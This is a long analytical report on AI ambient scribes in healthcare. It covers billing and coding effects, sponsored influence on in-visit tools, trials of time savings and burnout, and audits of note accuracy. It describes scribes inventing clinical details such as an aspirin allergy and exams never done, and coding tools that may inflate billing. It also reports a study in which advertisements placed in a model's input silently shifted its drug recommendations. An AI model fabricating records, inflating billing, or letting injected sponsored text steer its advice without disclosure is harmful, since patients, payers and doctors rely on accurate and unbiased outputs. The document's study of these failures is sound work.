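The anaemia example points more towards coding software than scribes, because a program can identify anaemia from a new mother's blood test results without listening to the consultation. Human coders could have done this too. Trilliant's data on office visits are more relevant to scribes, because the level of a visit depends on what the doctor and patient dealt with, but the figures also include the effect of any coding tools the six systems used.

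Some products make it harder still to separate AI scribes from coding software. Wennberg and colleagues quote a scribe vendor's promise of an extra $13,000 per clinician a year, citing the company Ambience in a footnote. They also include Ambience in their separate list of coding software, alongside a 4% increase in "coding complexity" at John Muir Health, a Californian hospital group.

Other estimates of the extra revenue vary widely. Advisory Board (2026) cites a University of California San Francisco study in which doctors using a scribe brought in roughly $3,000 more a year. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, concluded in October 2026 that scribes and billing tools are raising costs. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system in the institute's study gained $1,004 per provider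 per month, or about $12,000 a year. Neither figure measures the effect of coding alone, because extra revenue can also come from more visits.

Neprash puts the price of a scribe at $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. The scribe doesn't pay for itself at the San Francisco figure, but pays for itself at least twice over at the Peterson figure. A hospital whose scribes don't pay for themselves has a good reason to switch on the billing features or, as Neprash expects, to press doctors to see more patients.

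Before its October report, the Peterson institute (PHTI) held a workshop for hospitals, insurers and vendors, which led to its *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026). The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all said in private that scribes were increasing coding intensity. Insurers have a reason to say this, but the providers' agreement is more telling because it goes against their interest. The groups agreed only on the direction of the change, not its size. Pearson also cautioned, according to Axios, that there were not yet good data for 2025, the year scribes became widespread.

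### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals publicly reject the insurers' claims. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls them unsubstantiated and offers other explanations: patients are older and have more chronic disease, and simple cases have moved from hospital wards to clinics, so the patients left on the wards are sicker on average. An index of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024.

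Moving simple cases from wards to clinics can raise the average severity of illness in both places, because a patient who is too well for a ward may still be sicker than most people in a clinic's waiting room. Gradual changes like these could account for some of Trilliant's trend, but not for an extreme case such as the hospital system where one diagnosis grew eightfold in two years.

Hospitals also dispute the test. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, a body for hospital finance staff, argues in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that many women with anaemia after childbirth need only iron, medication or observation. The lack of a transfusion therefore doesn't show that the diagnosis is false. This is a fair objection to the claims analysis, but it doesn't apply to the chart audit, which compared the diagnosis with clinical criteria.

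The hospital association notes that a commission advising Congress attributed $40 billion in overpayments to upcoding in Medicare Advantage, where insurers collect the extra money. Aetna settled federal allegations in March 2026, and Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare that May. The association says insurers describe their members as sick when the government is paying and as healthier when hospitals send the bill. The accusation is well supported, but it doesn't clear the hospitals, because both sides earn more when records make patients look sicker, though from different payers.

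Some insurers now reduce claims first and leave providers to dispute the cuts. According to Digital Health Insights, on 1 October 2025 Cigna began lowering many mid- and high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code. Large health systems can afford staff to defend their coding. A small clinic that never bought an AI scribe may also have its claims cut, even though it never received the extra revenue from using one.

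Trilliant Health thinks fraud is unlikely. It argues that because the software follows rules people have set, higher billing codes at six unrelated systems could be fraudulent only if vendors or doctors had conspired. But codes can rise without a conspiracy. If several companies each tune their suggestions to what hospitals will pay for, their products will all tend to suggest higher codes. The rules also leave room for judgment, because somebody has to decide whether a passing remark about diabetes counts as addressing it.

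### Telling a better record from an inflated one

Billing claims can't show whether a new code corrects an earlier omission or records an invented problem, because the code is the same in both cases. For anaemia, the missing evidence is the blood count. If the newly coded women had low haemoglobin, the hospitals had been under-coding before, but if most of them had normal results, the codes are inflated.

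Office visits need a different check. Trilliant points out that scribes create a time-stamped record of each encounter, which an auditor could compare with the claim. Experienced coders could listen to a random sample of visits and assign a level without knowing what the clinic billed or whether it used AI. They would need the recording because a note that exaggerates the visit would also support the inflated code. The sample would have to include visits billed too low, since auditors who review only expensive claims will find only overcharging. The audit would also have to take place before the vendor deletes the audio.

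A health system could test whether the software's billing-code suggestions raise billing by giving every doctor the same scribe and turning on the suggestions for a random half. If billing rises only in that half, the suggestions caused the increase. Comparing both halves with doctors still waiting for a scribe would show how note-taking alone affects billing. Hospitals already have most of what they would need to run this test.

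### Payment enters the conversation

The practices described so far concern what happens to the note. Newer features introduce payment considerations during the visit, when the doctor can still change what they and the patient discuss.

The clearest case is Abridge's Care Signals, which displays conditions to document during the visit. Abridge promises on its product page, *The right conditions addressed in the visit, not in the back office*, that documentation for risk adjustment becomes "a natural byproduct of great care". Linking each diagnosis to words spoken in the room does make it easier to defend, and guards against one real abuse. Kaiser Permanente, which helped design the tool, agreed to pay $556 million to settle federal allegations of fraudulent coding, which largely concerned diagnoses that doctors had added to records after the visit.

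But it matters who chose the topic. If the software did, the record will accurately describe a discussion that might never have happened otherwise. Abridge also says that its tool never alters or removes existing documentation, which it presents as a way of leaving clinicians in control. The policy does leave them in control, but a tool built purely for accuracy would also point out diagnoses that no longer apply, and those corrections would usually lower the payment. An outsider could run a simple test of a product's purpose by counting how often it suggests removing a diagnosis.

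Insurers are also becoming involved in the visit. Healthcare Innovation's *Abridge Seeks to Connect Care Delivery, Payment, Research* describes a coalition, announced in June 2026, between Abridge, Aetna and two health systems, Emory Healthcare and Hartford HealthCare. Abridge wants to connect documentation to claims during the visit, so that insurers can decide some claims almost at once. It is also working with a professional association of medical coders to check the quality of its codes. Connecting visits to claims could help a patient, who might learn before leaving that her insurance won't pay for a scan, while there is still time to choose another. It could also put the insurer's preference on the screen before the doctor has decided which scan is best. Which of these happens depends on whether the insurer's message arrives before or after the doctor's decision, and whether the screen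 labels it as the insurer's.

At the same event, Abridge announced an investment from the drug maker Eli Lilly. The software could be used to spot patients who might qualify for a clinical trial, and the example given was Alzheimer's disease, for which Lilly sells a drug. For a patient with few options, hearing about a trial may be the most useful part of the visit. Such referrals are also very valuable to a company that needs participants. There is no evidence that Lilly has influenced what Abridge shows doctors, but patients would still want to know whether the software looks for every suitable trial or favours an investor's, and whether anyone pays for each referral.

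### When a drug maker paid for the alert

A drug company has already paid to influence what doctors see on their screens. Practice Fusion sold patient-record software that showed doctors alerts as they worked. It took nearly $1 million from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, in return for an alert about pain that was meant to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Purdue pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

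According to the department, Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its alerts, set the criteria for when an alert appeared and, in some cases, draft the wording. It pitched the alerts to the companies by citing the extra sales they would bring. To doctors, the alerts looked like ordinary clinical advice. This required neither AI nor a microphone, but an assistant that hears a patient describe her pain could time such an alert much better, and it might contain no written rule for an investigator to find.

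### Advertising

Advertising openly to doctors is legal, and it already allows OpenEvidence, a tool many doctors use, to answer their clinical questions for free. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey* quotes a *JAMA* article describing this arrangement and objects to the practice. EBSCO sells a competing reference work, DynaMed, so it has its own reasons to object. In 2025 OpenEvidence added a feature that transcribes visits and drafts notes, making it an ambient assistant funded partly by companies that want to sell to doctors.

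Researchers from Harvard and Mount Sinai tested whether advertising can sway a model's advice, in an experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They ran more than 258,000 queries on twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using 33 cases written by physicians. In the main test, a model had to choose one of four drugs for a patient. Sometimes an advertisement for one of the drugs came just before the case. It was clearly labelled as paid and described the drug without asking the model to recommend it. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the advertised drug's share of the answers rose from 35% to 47.6%.

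The most detailed account, in French, is *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026). Advertisements shifted the recommendations of the three Gemini models by more than 20 points and those of OpenAI's models by 3 to 18, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from never chosen to always chosen. The advertisements changed which acceptable drug the models chose, but did not get them to recommend an unproven supplement or an unsuitable treatment, so a doctor checking the answer against guidelines would find nothing wrong with it. Only about 30% of answers mentioned the advertisement, and the models expressed the same confidence as before.

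The test used only single-question conversations and did not measure what doctors went on to prescribe. It covered model versions available in February 2026, several of which have since been replaced. The researchers also put the advertisement directly into the model's input. An advertisement displayed beside a finished answer can't change that answer, though it may still change the doctor's mind. Whether advertising affects an ambient assistant's answers therefore depends largely on whether sponsored text can enter the model's input, including through any articles it retrieves during the visit.

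Some companies refuse advertising. UpToDate, which Abridge's software uses, is funded by subscriptions and accepts no advertisements, and DynaMed has the same policy. The model developer Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertisements, a month after OpenAI announced plans to bring them to ChatGPT.

Marketing can still influence an assistant that refuses advertisements, because models learn from text that marketing has shaped. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a *Nature Health* study in which five leading models strongly favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient, even though they had been shown no advertisements. In a simulation, following the models' choices would have substantially raised spending on the drugs.

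## What did the early scribe deployments show?

Hospitals adopted ambient scribes mainly to relieve doctors of paperwork, though billing departments may also have benefited. Nearly half of American physicians report symptoms of burnout, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, and evenings spent finishing notes are one cause. The first large studies covered only scribes that draft notes, not tools that make live suggestions. They found that doctors who used the scribes generally felt better but saved only a little time.

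### Two randomised trials

From November 2024 to January 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly divided 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties into three groups. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use a rival scribe, Nabla, and the control group worked as usual. The table gives the results from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data.

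| Difference from the control group | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing each note | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
| Mini-Z, a survey of burnout, stress and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |

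UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the first row in seconds. Time per note fell by 41 seconds for Nabla users, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, but it also fell by 18 seconds for the control group. That leaves a saving of about 23 seconds per note from the scribe.

The average includes visits where doctors didn't use the scribe, and they used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla's whole gain came from the visits where doctors used it, it saved nearly 80 seconds on each of those notes. But doctors could choose those visits, and probably chose ones where they expected the scribe to help.

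The well-being results were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm them. They received one report of a mild adverse event in a trial where doctors used a scribe in roughly 15,000 visits. That count includes only harm that somebody noticed and reported within two months. Doctors said the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, with average frequency ratings on a five-point scale of 2.7 for DAX (2.4 to 3.0) and 2.8 for Nabla (2.6 to 3.0).

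The other trial ran at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, from August 2024 to March 2025, using Abridge's scribe. Researchers randomly assigned its 66 practitioners to start in week 1, 7 or 13, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Everyone eventually got the scribe, and those still waiting served as the comparison group for those who had started. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a survey completion rate of 99.7%.

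Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribe lowered a combined score for exhaustion and detachment from other people by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, gives a p-value of 0.04 for this increase, which would usually count as significant. But the researchers had split the customary 5% allowance for false positives between the trial's two main outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025. If the scribe did make the job more rewarding, the gain was small.

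Practitioners spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes, or about 21 minutes. They also appeared to do half an hour less work outside working hours, but that figure depended on a few extreme observations. When Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3%, it shrank to 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes, with an interval that reached zero. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* says documentation time fell by 30 minutes a day, which matches the less reliable figure for after-hours work rather than the 21 minutes for notes.

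Abridge did not fund the Wisconsin trial, and UCLA funded its own trial with help from the National Institutes of Health. Doctors in both trials necessarily knew whether they had a scribe, so their survey answers may partly reflect pleasure at getting one or disappointment at having to wait.

### Why before-and-after surveys flatter the scribe

The most striking burnout figures come from studies without a control group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 263 clinicians in six health systems before they started using Abridge and again 30 days later. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, a drop of 13.1 percentage points (6.5 to 19.7). One site left out the burnout question, so this result is based on 186 clinicians.

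Jacqueline You and colleagues followed more than 1,400 clinicians at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. UCSF's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that burnout dropped from 51% to 29% at Mass General Brigham. At Emory, the share reporting that documentation had a good effect on their well-being rose by 30.7 percentage points, according to RheumNow. RheumNow also reports low response rates at both centres, ranging from 11% to 30%, so the results leave out most of the 1,400.

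Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore ‘Joy’ in Medicine* states that the scribes "led to" the fall in burnout, but a survey of this kind can't establish that they caused it.

People who volunteer to try a new tool tend to like new tools. They may also sign up when their paperwork is at its worst, and some would have felt better a month or two later anyway. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have wanted to please the managers who had brought in the scribe, since the survey wasn't anonymous. Abridge sent the questionnaires at five of the six sites, and the questions in the second round began with the words "With Abridge". Independent researchers at Yale did the statistics and committed in advance to publishing the results even if they found no effect, which guards against selective reporting but doesn't remove these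 other sources of bias.

Missing answers can distort the results as much. Suppose 100 doctors try a scribe, 50 of them burnt out. The scribe cures 10 of them and doesn't affect anyone else, so burnout falls from 50% to 40%. Now suppose all 10 doctors it helped fill in the second survey, but only half of the other 90 do. Among the 55 who answered both times, 30 were burnt out before and 20 are now. Burnout seems to fall from 55% to 36%, a drop of 18 points when the true drop was 10, even though nobody gave a false answer. In Olson and colleagues' study, 272 of 451 participants completed both surveys.

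In the UCLA study, doctors using Nabla sped up by 41 seconds, but doctors without a scribe also sped up by 18 seconds. Without that control group, the researchers would have credited Nabla with the full 41 seconds.

*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 160 volunteers tried two products in random order. Burnout scores fell with both, and one product saved about three minutes a day more on notes than the other. But every participant had a scribe, so the trial can compare the products but can't show how much of the fall in burnout either of them caused.

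### Minutes saved at five health systems

For time, which software can log without asking anybody, there is a much bigger comparison. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared 1,809 clinicians who took up a scribe at five American academic health systems with 6,772 who did not. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* gives the results per eight-hour day:

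- documentation took 16 minutes less (13.7 to 18.3)
- total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes (9.1 to 17.7)
- work in the record outside working hours fell by 3.1 minutes, with an interval from 6.8 minutes less to half a minute more

Clinicians also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Total time in the record fell by less than documentation time did, so clinicians probably spent some of the saved time on other work there, such as answering patients' messages or checking the drafts. NEJM Clinician puts the saving at about two minutes per hour of clinical care, which is small given that primary care clinicians were spending roughly an hour in the record for every hour with patients.

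Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their notes saved 27.3 minutes a day on documentation. Others might not save as much by using it more, because people use a tool most when it suits the way they work.

Reviews that pool such studies leave a wide range of outcomes possible. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* examined 13 studies of scribes, mostly of Abridge or DAX, and calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of results another hospital might see if it tried a scribe. For burnout, the intervals included the possibility of no benefit.

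### Why burnout fell by more than the time saved would suggest

Saving a quarter of an hour a day seems too little to reduce burnout much. The five-system study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Do AI scribes prevent clinician burnout?* that the time savings are "unlikely to fully account for" the drop in burnout. In the UCLA trial, DAX users saved no measurable time, yet their exhaustion fell at least as much as that of Nabla users. The trial assigned DAX at random, so enthusiasts choosing it for themselves can't explain the result.

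Doctors also misjudge how much time they save. At the University of California, San Francisco, 86.5% of 252 physicians said that a scribe had reduced their documentation time. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), researchers compared these answers with the software's logs and found no overall association. They estimated that a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour had only a 42.5% chance of saying that the scribe had cut documentation time significantly, compared with 31% for a physician whose time hadn't changed.

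*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in a single medical group that found the same gap between perceived and logged time savings. Most participants thought they were saving hours of work outside the clinic each week, but logs showed that heavy users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. This pilot found no significant change in burnout.

The usual explanation is that a scribe saves effort more than time. Without one, a doctor has to remember the details of a visit until there is time to write them down, and then start from a blank page. Correcting a draft may take almost as long but demand less. Participants in Olson and colleagues' study rated the mental load of writing notes at 7.10 out of 10 before the scribe and 4.46 with it, a far bigger change than the 54 minutes a week they thought they were saving after hours. Human scribes may have a similar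 effect. Olson and colleagues cite a study of 37 primary care physicians in which the odds of burnout fell by 85% with remote human scribes, though the study ran into the first year of the pandemic, when burnout was changing for other reasons.

Clinicians may also benefit from finishing their notes sooner, even if editing them takes just as long. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that clinicians in a network of emergency departments finished AI-drafted notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients who stayed in hospital and 6.0 hours earlier for those who went home. However, the 164 clinicians who wrote some notes with AI and some without spent about as long editing either kind.

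Some of the improvement may be a placebo effect, or gratitude to an employer for reducing paperwork. Such effects should fade as the novelty wears off. The benefit held steady in the Wisconsin trial, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the trial lasted only 24 weeks. This explanation and the others could all be true of the same doctor.

### Longer notes for the next reader

Time logs show how long clinicians spend writing notes, but not how long other people spend reading them. In November, *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reported on a study in which scribes modestly reduced clinicians' documentation time but their notes got longer. Earlier studies had found the same. According to the review *For the record*, notes got longer even as clinicians typed a smaller share of the text.

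Some of the extra length may be useful detail that a hurried doctor would have left out. But if a longer note takes each later reader 10 seconds more to read, three readers together lose more than the 23 seconds that Nabla saved at UCLA.

Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, followed a 2025 pilot in general practices and hospital clinics in two counties in the English Midlands. They interviewed 45 people, including clinical and secretarial staff, managers and vendors, and observed 16 hours of consultations. One GP needed five minutes to read the AI's note of a patient's last visit, when the GP's own brief notes would have taken 20 seconds. Some clinicians also found that AI summaries, unlike their own notes, didn't help them remember the patient.

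Participants reported no material time savings overall, because clinicians and secretaries spent the time they gained cutting irrelevant detail, adding missing doses and moving text into the right place. None of them supported a full roll-out of the system, which was built into the patient record, although most were hopeful about later versions.

English GPs had less to gain than many American doctors, because most already typed short notes during the consultation. The pilot was also small, and the follow-up interviews took place only about a month after participants started, when they were still learning. Cresswell and colleagues cite another British study, at several sites, in which consultations became 8.2% shorter.

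Some doctors changed how they talked to make sure the scribe recorded their reasoning. They announced what they were doing, "as if there was a ghost in the room", as one GP put it, and felt more robotic. Others thought saying their reasoning aloud was good practice. Many also reported better eye contact and fewer distractions.

### What patients noticed

In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers in Singapore timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians, some with a scribe and some without. Eye contact rose from 69.6% of the consultation to 77.1% with the scribe, while consultation length didn't change significantly. Of 39 patients surveyed, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, and none reported discomfort. The survey went only to patients whose doctor had used the scribe, so it has no comparison group.

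The benefit was harder to find when researchers had a comparison. The single-group pilot that found no change in burnout also found no significant change in patients' ratings of whether the clinician had listened to them. Patients may not notice a little more eye contact, or their ratings may already have been high.

The Wisconsin team interviewed patients at greater length. The patients described more attentive clinicians, clearer explanations and more readable notes. But only 20 of the 856 people invited took part, so they probably had an unusual interest in the subject.

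### Whether patients were better served

None of these studies tested whether patients' health improved. The Wisconsin researchers planned to record whether patients came back within two weeks, but a quick return can mean either careful follow-up or a problem the first visit didn't solve.

In a commentary published with the five-system study, researchers at Kaiser Permanente wrote that the evidence so far covers the outcomes "that are easiest to count", such as minutes, visits and billing. They wanted to know whether the time saved goes into better care, and warned that health systems could waste it by scheduling more patients. The outcomes counted so far matter most to clinicians and their employers, who choose and pay for the scribe. Patients have more reason to ask whether the doctor picked up on a worry they mentioned on the way out, whether they understood how to take their tablets,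 and whether anyone followed up their test results.

Answering those questions would take larger and longer trials, because serious harm is rare and often discovered late. The UCLA trial covered 72,000 visits, but it lasted two months at a single centre. UCLA Health calls for longer, multi-institution studies that measure the quality and experience of care.

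## How accurate are the notes?

Doctors in the UCLA trial said their drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies. Inaccuracy is harder to measure than the time a note takes, because somebody has to decide what counts as an error. In the most detailed attempt, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 177 of the 565 resulting notes, or 31.3% (27.0 to 35.6). They also found that this figure depends a great deal on the reviewer's strictness.

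### How the audit worked

None of the consultations involved a real patient. In 57 of them, British doctors saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. Two of the scribes listened to replayed audio. The third received transcripts, so it couldn't make speech-recognition errors. It wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats.

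An AI model then compared every note with its transcript twelve times. It checked for one type of error in each of the first eleven passes, such as a wrong dose or a confusion of left and right, and for any other errors in the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 7,780 of them as unimportant, and nobody reviewed those further.

The other 5,898 candidates went to two AI models from different companies. Each read the full note and transcript and was told to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. When the two disagreed, a third model decided. Only 618 candidates, about one in ten, passed this review. Different passes often found the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

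Two clinicians checked samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. Sebastian Fox, a physician who had also designed the audit, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors. A clinician with no other part in the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. This suggests that few of the 618 upheld errors are false alarms. But the two clinicians also judged genuine all 13 candidates they saw that the models had rated important and then rejected. The models may have discarded real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error. The clinicians turned down only one of 46 items, so the check can't separate these explanations. Including a few invented errors would have helped to do so.

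### What the scribes got wrong

Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations after telephone calls. During one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still has a physical examination section describing the rash. The same kind of error appeared in ten consultations. It matters because a later reader will trust a doctor's observation more than a patient's description over the phone.

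In another consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace. Two scribes recorded the splint as treatment given. Kuhn had warned that drafts can keep a statement the speaker later corrects, but the error didn't fit any category in the published classifications that Fox and colleagues used. All the examples come from this one consultation, so they don't show how often the error happens.

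The largest group of errors, 111 of the 618 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note recorded half the actual dose of paracetamol. Another listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of ibuprofen. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so the invented allergy could keep a patient from getting it.

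A further 93 findings concerned invented names and sexes. One patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The audit gave the scribes no patient records, which would usually supply a name in normal use. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. But access to records wouldn't correct the scribes' tendency to fill gaps with plausible details instead of leaving them blank.

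One scribe also left out diagnoses that the doctor had told the patient. Its note might contain the advice for gastroenteritis but not the word "gastroenteritis". Notes from the other two had no recorded omissions of this kind but far more invented dates, so a doctor warned about "AI scribes" in general may not know what to look for.

The 31.3% figure depends partly on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and below 20% for the scenarios the researchers had written, so scripted tests may make scribes look better than they are. The audit covered only drafts, and nobody measured how many of these errors a doctor would fix before signing. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they benefit if hospitals worry about accuracy. They have not released the notes, but they have released their instructions and findings, so others can repeat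 the audit on any scribe they can use.

### Changing only the reviewer's instruction

Fox and colleagues then had the stricter of their two models re-review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes. They gave it the same notes and transcripts and changed only the instruction. The model was now to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one, rather than reject a candidate whenever it could defend the note.

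| Reviewer | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to break ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, the model upheld every candidate error it had upheld before, plus 902 more. For example, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the candidates involving text under the wrong heading, because one can nearly always argue that the information is still in the note. The lenient reviewer upheld 88.5% of them, because most people would want the text moved.

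Neither figure is the true error rate. The strict one counts only errors that are hard to dispute, while the lenient one counts anything a careful reader would want to fix. A hospital estimating how much editing its doctors face needs a figure closer to the lenient one. The choice of model also mattered. Given the same strict instruction, one model found errors in twice as many notes as the other. An audit built around the model that found fewer might have reported errors in about half the notes.

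Companies that sell scribes have also found that the error rate depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite one company whose rate of flagged errors fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when its researchers stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences. A hospital therefore learns little from a quoted error rate of 9% unless it knows what the company counted.

### Why published error rates disagree

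Earlier audits found that most errors were omissions. In Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, trainee doctors read scripted visits aloud to two products and found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes, 70% of which had at least one. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated visits to five products and graded the notes against lists of key facts. About a quarter of the facts were missing or wrong. Fox and colleagues also cite Annessa Kernberg and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts in 2024.

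| Audit | How the reviewers judged | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Trainee doctors flagged errors after reading the script | 83% and 54% for the two products |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders used lists of key facts | 76% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | Experts used lists of key facts | 86% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models rejected anything defensible | 23% |

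The strict panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because a reviewer can check whether something in the note was said, but has to judge whether something said belonged in the note. A reviewer with a list of facts, by contrast, will notice every missing one. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, 10 were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A reader who looks only under "allergies" would still miss an allergy mentioned under "social history".

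The review standard doesn't explain everything. When Fox and colleagues applied different standards to identical candidates, the share of omissions only ranged from 22% to 34%, well short of 54%. The product matters too, since the two that Biro and colleagues tested differed by 29 points under the same reviewers. What the reviewers were looking for probably also matters, but Fox and colleagues didn't test that.

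Studies also report omissions as a share of different totals. Suppose ten notes should each contain 20 facts, and the only error is that one note is missing two of them. Then 10% of the notes have an omission, 1% of the facts are missing, and omissions make up 100% of the errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, where doctors rated drafts from their own visits.

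Whether notes are judged good overall can depend on the standard used. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that all six products left something out, yet the evaluators rated every product's notes "good" or "excellent".

### Why omissions are hard to catch

Omissions are harder for doctors to notice than fabrications, because doctors have to remember what is missing rather than recognise that a sentence on the screen is wrong. Biro and colleagues point out that omissions get even harder to notice when doctors check their notes after seeing several other patients. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, doctors typically began rating a draft about four hours after the visit.

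Omissions from the notes can be serious. In tests by Anderson and colleagues, two of five products left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin. Nine of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death involved omissions.

There is less direct evidence that doctors miss omissions more often than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as other kinds. Checking a reply to a written message probably demands less memory than checking a note of a conversation, so the result may not apply to AI scribes.

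AI checkers are clearly better at detecting added or altered information than omissions. Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The checkers judged each note separately against the transcript, and the researchers counted how often the flawed note got a worse result than its twin, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the checker, the figure was 79% to 94% for additions or alterations, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the good ones.

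Some omissions can't be found by checking a transcript, because nobody said the missing information aloud. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, gave a scribe video as well as sound while people went through their medicines in simulated interviews. The scribe left out only 10 of 2,160 details but got 36 others wrong, including a prawn allergy that it recorded as no known allergies. The drawback of this approach is that it requires a camera in the consulting room.

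### What doctors report from real visits

Taylor and colleagues studied drafts from real visits at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one volunteer doctors rated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they reported that the software had misattributed real remarks or wrongly included them. They found no problems in about two thirds of the drafts. In 5.3%, a doctor found an error that could cause serious harm if left in, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

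If that rate held for all 7,545 drafts in the pilot, about 400 would have contained such an error. The ratings are rough because each doctor judged their own visits and decided what counted as serious. Doctors left unchanged 14.9% of the drafts for which the company could supply editing data, though some of those may not have needed changes.

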